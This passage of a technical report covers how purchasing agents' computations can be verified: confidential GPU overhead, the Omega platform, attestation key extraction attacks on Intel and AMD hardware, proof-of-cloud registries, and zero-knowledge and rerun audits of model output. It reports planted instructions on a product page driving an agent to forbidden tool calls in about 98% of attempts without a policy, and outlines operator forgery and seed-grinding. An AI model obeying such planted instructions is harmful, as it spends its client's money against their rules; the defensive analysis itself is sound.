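| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 at once, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | The same | 3.6% |

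Wang and colleagues' published figures, 17.7% and 21.1%, differ from the table's because they divide the gap by the confidential throughput. The table uses the ordinary throughput, as the other two benchmarks do. Wang and colleagues also report that users waited 21.8% longer for the first token with Mistral-7B and 27.8% longer with Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran their benchmark with Secure Boot switched off, and a strict verifier might reject that configuration.

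The calculation itself slows very little. In Yin and Wang's tests on a B300, large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes mainly from transfers between the virtual machine and the GPU, each of which needs encryption and a staging buffer. In one profile, 1,138 small transfers each took about 1,357 microseconds longer than usual, which accounts for 1.54 seconds of the total slowdown of 1.56 seconds. The overhead in the table is only 1.1% because, at about one request a second, the link is idle most of the time.

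Asad and Grunseid attribute most of the loss on a single GPU to commands and not to data. Each command costs about 12 microseconds more in confidential mode, so

extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 µs

With Qwen3.5-9B, a step that normally took 4.51 milliseconds took 6.79 in confidential mode, and the added time corresponds to about 185 commands. Yin and Wang tested this explanation and rejected it, because sending commands one by one slowed both modes equally. The teams used different GPUs and software versions, so both may be right about their own systems. Under either explanation, the remedy is to cross less often and keep the model from waiting on each crossing. Changing one scheduling option raised Yin and Wang's throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 without confidential mode.

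When an agent returns to a long conversation, the server may have to copy the model's stored working state back to the GPU, a delay that affects agents more than chatbots. With a small model on the B300, this raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds, and the same scheduling option reduced it to 413. Loading a model can also be slow. GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one that Yin and Wang wrote for confidential mode. Most of their figures come from single runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

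None of this would determine the choice for an agent that places a few orders a day. But a company serving thousands of agents has to buy the extra capacity. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% for a single H100 before testing with real traffic.

### Several agents and several parties in one virtual machine

The simplest design gives each agent its own confidential virtual machine. According to *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, such a machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's SEV-SNP allows only about 500 on one server. The paper's platform, Omega, therefore puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine and runs the model on an H100 in confidential mode.

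Running agents together creates the risk that a hijacked agent could read another's memory. Omega separates them using an AMD processor feature that divides a virtual machine into privilege levels. A small trusted monitor runs at the highest level. The code for the GPU, storage and network runs one level below, along with an orchestrator that starts agents and checks their actions. The agents and the model service run at the lowest level. Each agent has its own address space and can reach the network only through the orchestrator.

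The evidence for the purchasing agent has to cover components from several parties. One company supplies the model, the operator supplies the agent's code and perhaps a small set of extra weights that adapts the model, and the client supplies the spending rules. Hashing everything for every order would be slow. In tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega therefore measures these three once and keeps the results in protected memory. For each request, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the result, which takes about 0.2 seconds, and combines the new hashes with the stored ones. Omega's term for this is differential attestation. The recipient can see from the combined report which hash belongs to each party's component.

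An engine in the orchestrator applies the spending rules, written in a small policy language, to each tool call before the call leaves the virtual machine. A rule can restrict which tool the agent calls, with which arguments and how many times. For example, the client could limit each order to 10,000 euros and the number of orders to five. The published list of conditions includes a counter for calls but no running total of an argument's values, so the client could not directly write "at most 50,000 euros a month" and let the agent decide how to divide it among orders.

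Omega detects rollback by attaching a number from a trusted counter to each entry in an agent's long-term memory, so a restored old copy has the wrong number.

In the tests, planted instructions led GPT-OSS-120B to make a forbidden tool call in about 98% of attempts without a policy and in none with one. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the matching policies themselves, and for one of the five kinds of attack, the policy only asks the user to confirm the action. The policy also only partly restored the agent's performance on its tasks. The agent made the correct tool call for 99% of ordinary tasks, 71.2% of tasks with a planted instruction, and 81% of those when the policy was active.

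The researchers checked the attestation protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol under stated assumptions. They proved that if a user accepts the combined report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result with the components the user requested. The proof assumes that AMD's and NVIDIA's attestation works and that the connection to the registry of components is secure. The "user" in the proof is the party that submitted the task, here the client, so the proof does not cover what a supplier can conclude from a forwarded report.

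The design isolates agents with the processor's privilege levels, but the prototype does not, and the researchers also evaluated it without the trusted boot. They estimate from a separate measurement that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to an agent's running time, but nobody has yet tested whether the barrier between agents holds. Without this isolation, each step of an agent's work took 36% longer on average than in an ordinary container, and 5 to 20% less time than in a confidential virtual machine of its own. The threat model excludes physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces) and denial of service.

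### What a valid report leaves out

If the supplier's verifier receives valid reports from the processor and the GPU, and every hash matches, the supplier has good evidence that a genuine processor started the approved harness, that the harness loaded the stated model and prompt, and that the order-signing key belongs to that virtual machine. It also has reason to believe that neither the cloud host nor the operator changed the harness from outside while it ran. The signatures do not prove that the enclave is secure, although NVIDIA's page describes the hardware as proving this mathematically. The same page lists application vulnerabilities among the things the design does not protect against.

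A flaw in the measured code is enough to defeat the spending check. For example, a harness might read "40.000", the usual German way of writing forty thousand, as forty. The order would pass the check and be signed, and every hash would be correct, because the approved version contains the mistake. Attestation would help the operator find out afterwards which orders the faulty version handled.

A valid report also doesn't rule out hostile input, such as the planted line on the rival's product page. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a partial defence for an AI system that scores grant applications. The system converts each submission to plain text, screens it for suspicious phrases, and records the hashes of the original and the converted version. Because the conversion runs outside the TEE, an auditor who suspects that someone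 removed a paragraph before the model saw it has to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes. The purchasing agent could treat product pages the same way, though a screen for known phrases will miss new ones.

The host can also influence an order by withholding messages. It carries all the network traffic, so it can drop the replies from two of three suppliers, even if encryption stops it from changing them. The agent sees two timeouts, picks the only offer it received, and truthfully records this. The host could also delay a signed order until the price has risen. The harness can limit the damage by refusing to buy with fewer than three offers and by putting an expiry time in each order. But the expiry time needs a clock that the host does not set, and the virtual machine may well get the date from the host.

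Many agents do not run their own model. If the purchasing agent's harness sends its prompts to another company's API, that company still needs to attest to its own machines, even if the operator uses a TEE. Bicakci cites a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a confidential virtual machine and publishes which versions of the model, runtime and system prompt it has approved. A measured harness could check that service's report before sending each prompt and stop if the check failed. If the model company offers no such report, the supplier has to trust that company's claim about which model produced the answer.

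## How hardware roots are broken and how a verifier recovers

A supplier can rely on a valid report only if the attestation key has never left the hardware. If the purchasing agent's operator gets a copy of that key, the operator can forge a report without running the approved harness. The operator takes the approved measurements, which are usually not secret, adds the supplier's nonce and the hash of a public key generated on a laptop, and signs the result. The verifier cannot distinguish this report from one produced by a genuine processor running the approved software, because the signature verifies, the certificates lead back to the manufacturer, the firmware version is current, and every measurement matches.

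An intruder who breaks into one confidential virtual machine may steal the agent's order-signing key, but the client can limit the damage by replacing the key. A thief who steals an attestation key can forge reports for any software on any computer, and every verifier that trusts the manufacturer will accept them. The thief can also use a forged report to obtain new secrets, such as a model's decryption key from a broker that releases it to approved virtual machines, and nobody can then take the weights back.

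### Reading the memory bus

In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted such keys from current Intel servers. The processor encrypts protected memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer on the connection between processor and memory cannot decrypt the traffic but can see when a value recurs. The values the processor reads while computing a signature depend on secret numbers, and the recurrences reveal those numbers.

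The researchers built their observing device from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas an earlier estimate for this kind of equipment was about $170,000. One fraudulent order for 40,000 euros would more than pay for it. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, which the purchasing agent's operator already has, but the operator would still need someone with the skill to use the device. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the extraction takes about 15 minutes.

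The key came from a machine with the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's checks can return. It certifies the machine's attestation keys, so Chuang and colleagues could use it to certify keys of their own and sign SGX or TDX reports on any computer. They also ran GPU work with no protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. They did this without breaking the GPU, by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in another computer and forging the processor report, the only evidence that could have shown the mismatch.

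The signing key extracted on AMD's Zen 5 processors belonged to software inside a confidential virtual machine and was not AMD's attestation key. The difference may not matter much to a supplier, because if the stolen key were the purchasing agent's order-signing key, the operator could sign orders that had never passed the spending check.

Two related attacks from earlier in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap read memory traffic passively, as TEE.fail does, while Battering RAM interfered with addresses to reach protected memory by another route. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that both were specific to Intel's third-generation Xeon platforms. It also confirms that the TEE.fail attack extends to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6, which use DDR5, so a buyer can't avoid the problem by choosing a newer server. The Hacker News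 (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

### Attacks that need only software

An attacker with control of the host can sometimes break a TEE without touching the hardware. The table lists the main software attacks on AMD processors from 2025 and 2026 alongside the memory-bus attacks. Most entries follow the survey of earlier work in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), which also introduces the last attack in the table.

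| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it undermines | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to a DDR4 server | Protected memory, including Intel attestation keys | Intel treats both as out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access to a DDR5 server | Intel attestation keys, and software's own keys on AMD | Neither company plans a fix |
| EntrySign (2025) | Control of the host | The check that AMD's microcode (the processor's internal code) is genuine | Update with a new version number |
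| RMPocalypse (2025) | Control of the hypervisor | The table that records which virtual machine owns each memory page | Update with a new version number |
| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the host during start-up | The routing of memory traffic inside the processor | Update with a new version number |
| StackWarp (2026) | Control of the host | The data and sequence of instructions in a running virtual machine | Update with a new version number |
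| BadFuse (2026) | Control of the host and its stored firmware | The secret behind all attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan | AMD saw no need for action |

Intel's TDX has had software attacks too. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists TDXdown and Heckler for 2024.

BadFuse matters most for attestation, because it defeats the mechanism that makes the other updates effective. AMD's older SEV design used one key for all firmware versions. An attacker could install an old, vulnerable version, extract the key, and forge reports that claimed the newest version. SEV-SNP's version-specific keys come instead from a chain of hashes that starts from a root seed stored in the chip's fuses. In simplified form, for one layer of firmware,

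s₂₅₅ = root seed, and sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Version 8 firmware receives a value derived from s₈, along with what it needs to compute the values for earlier versions. It cannot compute s₉, because that would require reversing the hash function. So if an attacker takes over version 8, a verifier that requires version 9 is still safe.

An attacker who has the root seed can derive the keys for every version, so the chain no longer protects anyone. Shen and Qin found that AMD had stopped software from reading the fuses on Milan, its first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, but not from writing to them. They recovered the seed by combining this with a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. An earlier attack on the same generation manipulated the processor's voltage and required opening the case. Shen and Qin's attack needs administrator control and the ability to replace firmware on the circuit board,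 which a server's management controller can provide remotely, so a cloud host's administrator might be able to carry it out without physical access to the server.

AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. This does not help a verifier, because the flawed start-up code is permanently built into the chip and cannot block old firmware, and an attacker with the seed can produce even the newest version's key. Shen and Qin tested one processor model and claim the result only for Milan. Until someone shows that the seed is safe on Milan processors, a supplier should probably refuse reports from them when it suspects whoever administers the host.

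Some attacks exploit gaps in the measurements instead. A host normally gives each virtual machine ACPI tables, which describe its hardware and can contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs. BadAML, published in 2025, used these programs to insert code into confidential virtual machines without altering the launch measurement. According to the Ritual employee's post, Intel's guest firmware can measure the tables, but Google had published no signed values to compare them with. A designer should ask the provider for such values or use a kernel that ignores the programs.

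### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel says TEE.fail changes nothing because the company had already declared physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. In an earlier statement about WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel cited its 2021 publication describing the limits of its memory encryption. Against someone with physical access, the encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against alteration or replay. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory.

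Chuang and colleagues do not dispute that the companies said this, but they object that people deploy TEEs for a purpose the companies exclude. The security of server TEEs depends on a data centre operator keeping attackers away from the hardware, yet many applications use them so that nobody has to trust the operator. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the appeal of TEEs as separating the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it. A remote user who relies on that separation cannot see who has access to the chip, because an ordinary TDX report looks the same whether the server is in a guarded data centre or a garage.

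The companies' position is reasonable for a customer who rents from a large cloud provider and fears hackers or other tenants. In the post, the Ritual employee describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres, and argues that installing a device there would involve enough people to risk exposure. The employee also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as calling it a bad idea to remove the host from the trust boundary. In her view, the technology is meant to make it too expensive to force a provider to disclose customers' data.

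The researchers' objection is decisive for self-attestation because the supplier suspects the purchasing agent's operator, who has the server in its own office. The operator can open the server, work undisturbed, and repeat the attack on another server if someone revokes the key. A TEE in that office still protects the agent from remote intruders, but it only raises the operator's cost of producing a convincing false attestation from nothing to about $1,000 and some skilled labour. That is too little to secure a 40,000-euro order. The supplier gets useful evidence only if someone other than the operator holds the hardware and the supplier can confirm this.

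### Versions, revocation and new keys

When a manufacturer fixes a flaw with an update, it raises the firmware's version number, and verifiers can then raise the minimum version they accept. Version checks did not stop TEE.fail because the machine was already up to date when the researchers extracted its key.

A verifier that rejected old firmware on the day of an update would also reject many honest machines, since operators need time to test the update and restart. Most verifiers will therefore need a grace period. Suppose a fix appears on 1 March and the verifier accepts the old version until 31 March. A dishonest operator can postpone the update and exploit the flaw that the fix has just drawn attention to. If suppliers then accept verdicts up to seven days old, the last fraudulent order could go through on 7 April. The supplier can vary the grace period with the value of the order, perhaps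 allowing 30 days for orders under 1,000 euros and none for an order of 40,000.

If a particular key leaks, the manufacturer can put its certificate on a revocation list, which verifiers download and check. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, a guide to checking reports from Google's TDX machines, turns this check on with an explicit option, so a designer should make sure that the verifier actually uses it. After someone reports a leak, the longest time for which a forged report could still work is roughly

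time to publish the list + age of the verifier's stored copy + lifetime of a verdict

The count starts only when someone reports the leak. An operator that secretly copies its own machine's key has no reason to disclose this, and the reports it forges look normal. A verifier that keeps a record of machine identities might notice if one server appears to host more agents than it could run, but it would probably miss an operator that forges one report a month.

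The owner of an Intel platform can also give it a new instance identity by performing an SGX factory reset, after which endorsements of the old identity no longer match. This helps an honest owner recover, but a dishonest owner can extract the new key in the same way as the old one. AMD's root seed is permanently stored in the chip, so the safe remedy for a leaked seed is to replace the processor. Cloud providers can load their own signing keys onto AMD processors, but secure delivery of those keys depends on the chip's own key, so they don't solve the problem of a leaked seed.

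A key may leak before the current owner buys the machine. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK key?*, Elod asked on Intel's forum how to deal with second-hand processors whose keys someone might have extracted months or years before installation. Nobody had replied by late November 2025. A factory reset at installation, followed by an endorsement of the new identity, would reduce this risk, provided verifiers reject reports without a current endorsement.

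### Proof that a machine is in a data centre

Schemes that offer such endorsements are called "proof of cloud". Google offers one for its TDX machines. The certificate behind each TDX report contains an identifier for the physical processor, which anyone can look up in a registry that Google publishes. Each entry gives the machine's zone and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. If the purchasing agent's operator extracts a key from its own server, the matching certificate contains that server's identifier, which is not in the registry. The operator cannot replace it with a Google machine's identifier, because Intel has signed the certificate.

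The registry doesn't identify which customer's virtual machine made the report. To identify it, Google puts a hash of the project, zone and instance numbers in the report. The tool in Google's guide gets the expected numbers from a service inside Google's cloud, so a supplier elsewhere would need to get them another way, for example from the contract. If the supplier doesn't check these numbers, the operator could relay the challenge to a different virtual machine in the same data centre.

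Flashbots, a company that builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, has added the registry check to its verification library. The company says that anyone relying on a TEE must include the hosting provider in the trust model, and it would prefer a method that any provider could use. Intel has proposed such a method in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), which defines a signed statement that a platform with a given identity belongs to a named owner. The verifier compares the identity in the statement with the one in the report. Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking these statements.

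A statement of ownership doesn't show where the machine is or who guards it. The purchasing agent's operator could truthfully sign one for the server in its office. The supplier has to decide in advance whose signatures it accepts and which owners it considers able to protect hardware. It should also set a maximum age for these statements. The draft provides no way to withdraw a single endorsement and recommends short validity periods, but Intel's tool defaults to five years.

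zkVerify (2025), a member of the Proof of Cloud alliance of mostly blockchain companies, describes a public registry that links hardware identifiers to verified facilities, with several members signing each entry. The Ritual employee's post describes a less advanced registry, with only the lowest of three planned levels working and no way yet for outsiders to query it. At that level, people visit to confirm that a provider controls particular hardware. The next level would use the scheme from *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which ties a TEE's report to evidence from the infrastructure provider's TPM, so that the provider need not sign a separate endorsement. The highest level would add continuous monitoring.

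Some cloud services already include the provider's endorsement. Amazon signs every Nitro attestation itself, and Microsoft's Azure supplies a virtual TPM whose certificates lead to a Microsoft root. After the memory-bus attacks, according to the same post, every blockchain network that published a response either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so. They restricted access despite strong commercial reasons to admit anyone with a valid report.

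As with the virtual TPM, the practical choice for the purchasing agent is a cloud provider that the operator does not control, but the supplier should require proof that the report came from that provider. Governments may still be able to compel the provider to cooperate.

### Which old records survive a leak

A supplier that keeps its evidence for three years may learn during that time that the key used to sign it has leaked. Suppose investigators establish that someone extracted the key on 10 May and that the manufacturer revoked it on 1 August. The supplier has five quotes signed with that key and, for some of them, a statement from an independent timestamping service that the quote existed by a certain date.

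| Claimed date of quote | Independent timestamp | Still proves what ran? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 3 April | Yes | The key was still inside the hardware |
| 3 April | None | No | Someone could have signed it after 10 May and backdated it |
| 3 April | 15 May | No | It may date from the five days after the leak |
| 20 May | 20 May | No | Someone outside the hardware could already sign |
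| 2 September | 2 September | No | The key was on the revocation list |

A quote remains usable as evidence only if an independent timestamp places it before the earliest date on which the key could have leaked. The supplier may have good reason to believe the untimestamped quote from 3 April, because it chose the nonce and saw the reply arrive that day. But an arbitrator has only the supplier's word for this, and anyone with the leaked key could have produced a matching nonce and quote later.

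The order may still be genuine even though the quote of 20 May no longer proves it, and the client's bank may have a record of the payment that supports it. The supplier can also show that it checked the revocation list that day and found nothing, which may matter if the contract assigns losses according to who took reasonable care.

Investigators will often know only a range of dates for the leak. If it could have happened at any time after 1 February, the timestamped quote from 3 April cannot be trusted either. If the processor was second-hand and someone may have extracted the key before installation, no quote from that machine can be trusted.

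AMD's chain of keys lets a verifier trust some quotes without a timestamp, even after a leak. If an attacker obtained the values available to firmware version 8, the verifier can still trust quotes signed under version 9, whatever their date. Quotes signed under versions 7 and 8 need a timestamp from before the leak, because the attacker can compute both keys. If the root seed leaked, quotes signed under any version need one.

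Timestamps help less when a flaw let the host alter running software, as StackWarp did. The hardware signed the quotes on the timestamped dates, but the software may not have behaved as measured. The flaw existed before it was discovered, so the supplier has to judge how early the operator could have known about it.

To use any of this in a dispute, the supplier needs a verifier that can assess evidence as of a past date. A verifier that only applies today's revocation list will reject all five quotes, including the good one. The timestamp also has to cover the quote itself, because a timestamp on the order alone doesn't rule out a forged quote added later. If the supplier sends its hashes in a batch at midnight and the key leaked at noon, it can't prove that the morning's quotes predate the leak, so it should timestamp the quote for a large order separately, as soon as it arrives.

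## Proofs that do not rest on the operator's hardware

A supplier who cannot tell who guards the operator's server can ask for evidence that does not depend on the server's physical security. The operator can prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, or someone else can rerun the model and compare the results. If the agent calls a model on another company's servers, a witness can take part in that connection and vouch for what the servers returned.

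*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, December 2025) compares these options with trusted hardware. It estimates the overhead of a mathematical proof at 100 to 10,000 times the computation it covers, and describes such proofs as suitable only for small models. Systems published since then have reduced the overhead below that range.

### Proving a model's computation

The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, for example the root hash of a Merkle tree over them. For each answer it then proves the statement

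y = F(W, x, r)

where W stands for the committed weights, x for the prompt, r for the random seed, y for the answer and F for the model's exact computation. A checker needs the commitment, the prompt and the answer, but not the weights. Cryptographers call the proof zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the weights except that the statement is true.

These proofs work on whole numbers modulo a prime p, so the operator has to express F as additions and multiplications of such numbers. Multiplying inputs by weights fits this form directly. For steps such as exponentials, the operator uses a table of precomputed values and proves that each input-output pair it used is in the table. Arithmetic modulo p also treats 5 and p + 5 as the same number, which a dishonest operator could exploit to change the computation and still pass. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models,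 therefore sets bounds at every step that keep the true values below p.

Suppose one step of the model has weights (3, 5) and inputs (2, 4), so the correct result is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. To check it without the weights, the two sides draw a line through each pair of numbers. The line w(t) = 3 + 2t equals the first weight at t = 0 and the second at t = 1, and v(t) = 2 + 2t does the same for the inputs. Their product is

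g(t) = w(t) · v(t) = 6 + 10t + 4t²

The operator sends g, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26. The verifier then picks a random t, say 7, and computes g(7) = 272. The operator reveals w(7) = 17, with evidence that this value agrees with the commitment. The verifier computes v(7) = 16 and confirms that 17 × 16 = 272.

Now suppose the operator secretly runs a cheaper model with weights (3, 4), whose output is 22. It can send the polynomial 6 + 8t + 2t², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 22. But at t = 7 this polynomial equals 160, while the committed weights give 272. Two different quadratics agree at most at two points, and Solberg draws t from about 2¹²⁴ values, so there is practically no chance that t is one of those points.

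This method is called the sumcheck protocol, and it takes n such rounds for a list of 2ⁿ weights. The checks work backwards through the layers, from the answer to the prompt, because each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs. The verifier doesn't have to be present, because the operator can compute each random value as a hash of everything in the proof so far. Anyone can check the finished proof years later. The method also has no attestation key that could be stolen, so the supplier does not need to establish whether the proof predates a theft.

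### What a proof costs in late 2026

The largest model with a published proof is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Anthropic built the system that produced the proof, FlashProve, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and released it in November (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). Among the models with published proofs that use all their parameters for every token, Solberg's system handles the largest, which has about 32 billion. The table also gives Solberg's summary of the results for zkLLM, a system from 2024.

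| System | Model | Tokens proved together | Proving time on one GPU | Size of proof | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMa-2-13B | 2,048 | 803 s | Not compared | Not compared | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 s | 19 MB per request | 17 to 21 s per request | Yes |

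According to Help Net Security, FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a common program for serving models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Solberg reports that his system takes 41 to 50 times as long to run as his own serving program, or about 90 times as long as a faster one. Each system's developers took these measurements themselves. If the measurements are accurate, the lower end of Grigor and colleagues' estimate has fallen from 100 times to between 40 and 95 times, for models far larger than they had thought possible.

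Some older estimates were also too pessimistic. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats a calculation that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. The calculation multiplies 803 seconds by 2,000, but on Solberg's figures the 803 seconds already cover 2,048 tokens. Proving has become faster too. Anthropic says an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The start-up Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens a second with a different model, but it has not published its code and, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, labels its benchmarks "alpha results".

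An overhead of 50 or 90 times rules out proving every reply of a busy chat service, but it hardly matters for the purchasing agent. At Solberg's figure of 6.4 cents per 4,096-token proof, an order that took ten model calls would cost 64 cents to prove and keep one GPU busy for about 15 minutes.

### Why the operator has to serve a different model

The harder requirement is that the operator must serve a version of the model that uses only integers. Ordinary servers use floating-point numbers, and their rounding depends on the order in which the GPU adds them, so there is no single function F to prove. Solberg found that his integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a text benchmark. Integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

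An operator can't answer with its usual floating-point model and prove the answer later if someone complains. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored floating-point replies matched the integer version's preferred token at every position. FlashProve can apply a looser rule to such replies, but passing it is weaker evidence.

FlashProve proves only one generated token per request in its main benchmark, though a test that checked every token showed no difference in speed. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context, which three supplier offers could easily exceed, and it doesn't cover random sampling. Solberg's proofs cover the whole reply, including where it stops and any random sampling, which uses a seed derived from the client's nonce. But they are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so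 the system suits models whose weights are already public.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, claims to prove answers from unmodified floating-point servers with random sampling. The abstract gives a main proving time of 450 seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and describes part of the zero-knowledge argument as still open. A buyer should wait for someone else to reproduce the result.

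Checking a proof requires the whole prompt, including the competitors' offers, so the client or an arbitrator, rather than the supplier, would have to check it.

A variant that needs less computation proves only samples of the run. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals a few of them along randomly chosen paths from the answer back to the input. The paper reports that committing to a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a complete zkLLM proof. A single check may miss a false value that lies off the chosen paths, so the method is better for repeated audits than for a single large order.

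### Running the model again

An auditor who has the weights can repeat the computation instead of relying on a proof. But two runs often disagree even when the operator is honest. If a machine keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. GPUs also round, though more finely, and the order of addition can change with the number of other requests on the server. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times without random sampling, produced 80 different answers.

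One early difference can also change every token after it. The auditor therefore feeds the operator's whole answer through the model and checks each token given the ones before it. This is faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the positions at once.

Random sampling seems to make the comparison hopeless, but the randomness comes from a seed. In a common sampling method, the model gives each possible next token i a score ℓᵢ, the program adds noise gᵢ computed from the seed, and the token with the largest

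zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

wins, where T is the temperature, a setting for how much randomness to allow. An auditor with the same seed can reproduce the noise exactly. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, then measures how far the operator's token t* fell behind the auditor's own choice t̂:

δ = z(t̂) − z(t*)

Suppose the model is about to name a supplier, either North or South, at a temperature of 1. The auditor computes 5.10 + 0.20 = 5.30 for North and 5.00 + 0.29 = 5.29 for South. The operator's GPU rounded differently and computed 5.29 for North and 5.30 for South, so the agent wrote "South". Here δ = 5.30 − 5.29 = 0.01, which is harmless. If the operator had instead inserted a favoured supplier that scored 1.10, δ would be 5.30 − 1.10 = 4.20.

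The auditor averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished the full model from a version the operator had compressed to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that the compressed model's batch scored worse in more than 99.9% of pairs containing one batch from each. Small changes were harder to detect when the auditor used a different type of GPU. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, differences between GPUs partly hid a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

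An average can miss the tampering that matters most for an order. If the operator changes only the supplier's name in a 300-token answer, the later tokens still follow naturally from the altered text, and a single δ of 4.20 adds only 0.014 to the average. An auditor of purchases should use one of the alternative scores that Karvonen and colleagues describe, which give rare large deviations more weight, or look at the largest δ directly.

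The operator must not choose the seed. Otherwise it could try a thousand seeds, keep one that makes the real model choose the supplier the operator favours, and pass the audit. The seed can come from the client's nonce, as in Solberg's system.

Other methods compare the model's internal values, or activations. In TOPLOC, the operator records the positions and sizes of the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, and an auditor recomputes them and checks that they match within a tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC misses small deviations, such as those caused by compression, because it uses a single threshold for all models. Their version, Activation-DiFR, condenses the activations with random projections. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens, again with an AUC above 0.999.

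Neither kind of fingerprint shows that the model generated the text. The operator could write "order from South" by hand, run that sentence through the approved model, and submit activations that match perfectly. The auditor needs the token comparison with a fixed seed to guard against an operator who wants to steer orders.

### How much to audit

Running every answer again costs nearly as much as running the agent, so an auditor normally takes a sample. If it checks a random share q of the outputs and always recognises a false one, an operator who falsifies k outputs gets caught with probability

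1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With 1% of outputs checked and 300 falsified, that is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Falsified outputs | Chance of catching at least one with a 1% audit | Share to audit for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

A 1% audit works well against an operator who runs a cheaper model all month to save money, but it offers almost no protection against a single false order. If a false order earns the operator 40,000 euros and the auditor catches one in a hundred, only a penalty above 3.96 million euros makes the attempt unprofitable on average. It is simpler to audit every order above, say, 10,000 euros and sample the rest.

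An imperfect test lowers these numbers. If it recognises only half of the false outputs, the 95% falls to about 78%. Honest outputs can also fail the test. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an auditor who checks 300 honest outputs in a year will flag about three. The auditor should repeat those runs on the operator's type of GPU before accusing anyone.

The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict the sample. The operator has to commit to all its outputs, perhaps in a public log, before it learns which ones the auditor has picked. If it can omit outputs from the log, it will omit the false ones.

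### Testing for a swapped model from outside

A customer without the weights or the seed can still test whether an API behaves like the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) formalizes the problem: an auditor must decide from the answers alone whether they came from the advertised model's probability distribution. The provider might have substituted a smaller model of the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned model, or another company's model.

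Karvonen and colleagues summarise two such tests. Model Equality Testing collects answers from the API and from a trusted copy and checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance. For each prompt, the Rank-based Uniformity Test takes one answer from the API and about 100 from a local copy, then ranks the API's answer among the others by its probability under the local model. If the two models are the same, all ranks should be equally common across prompts.

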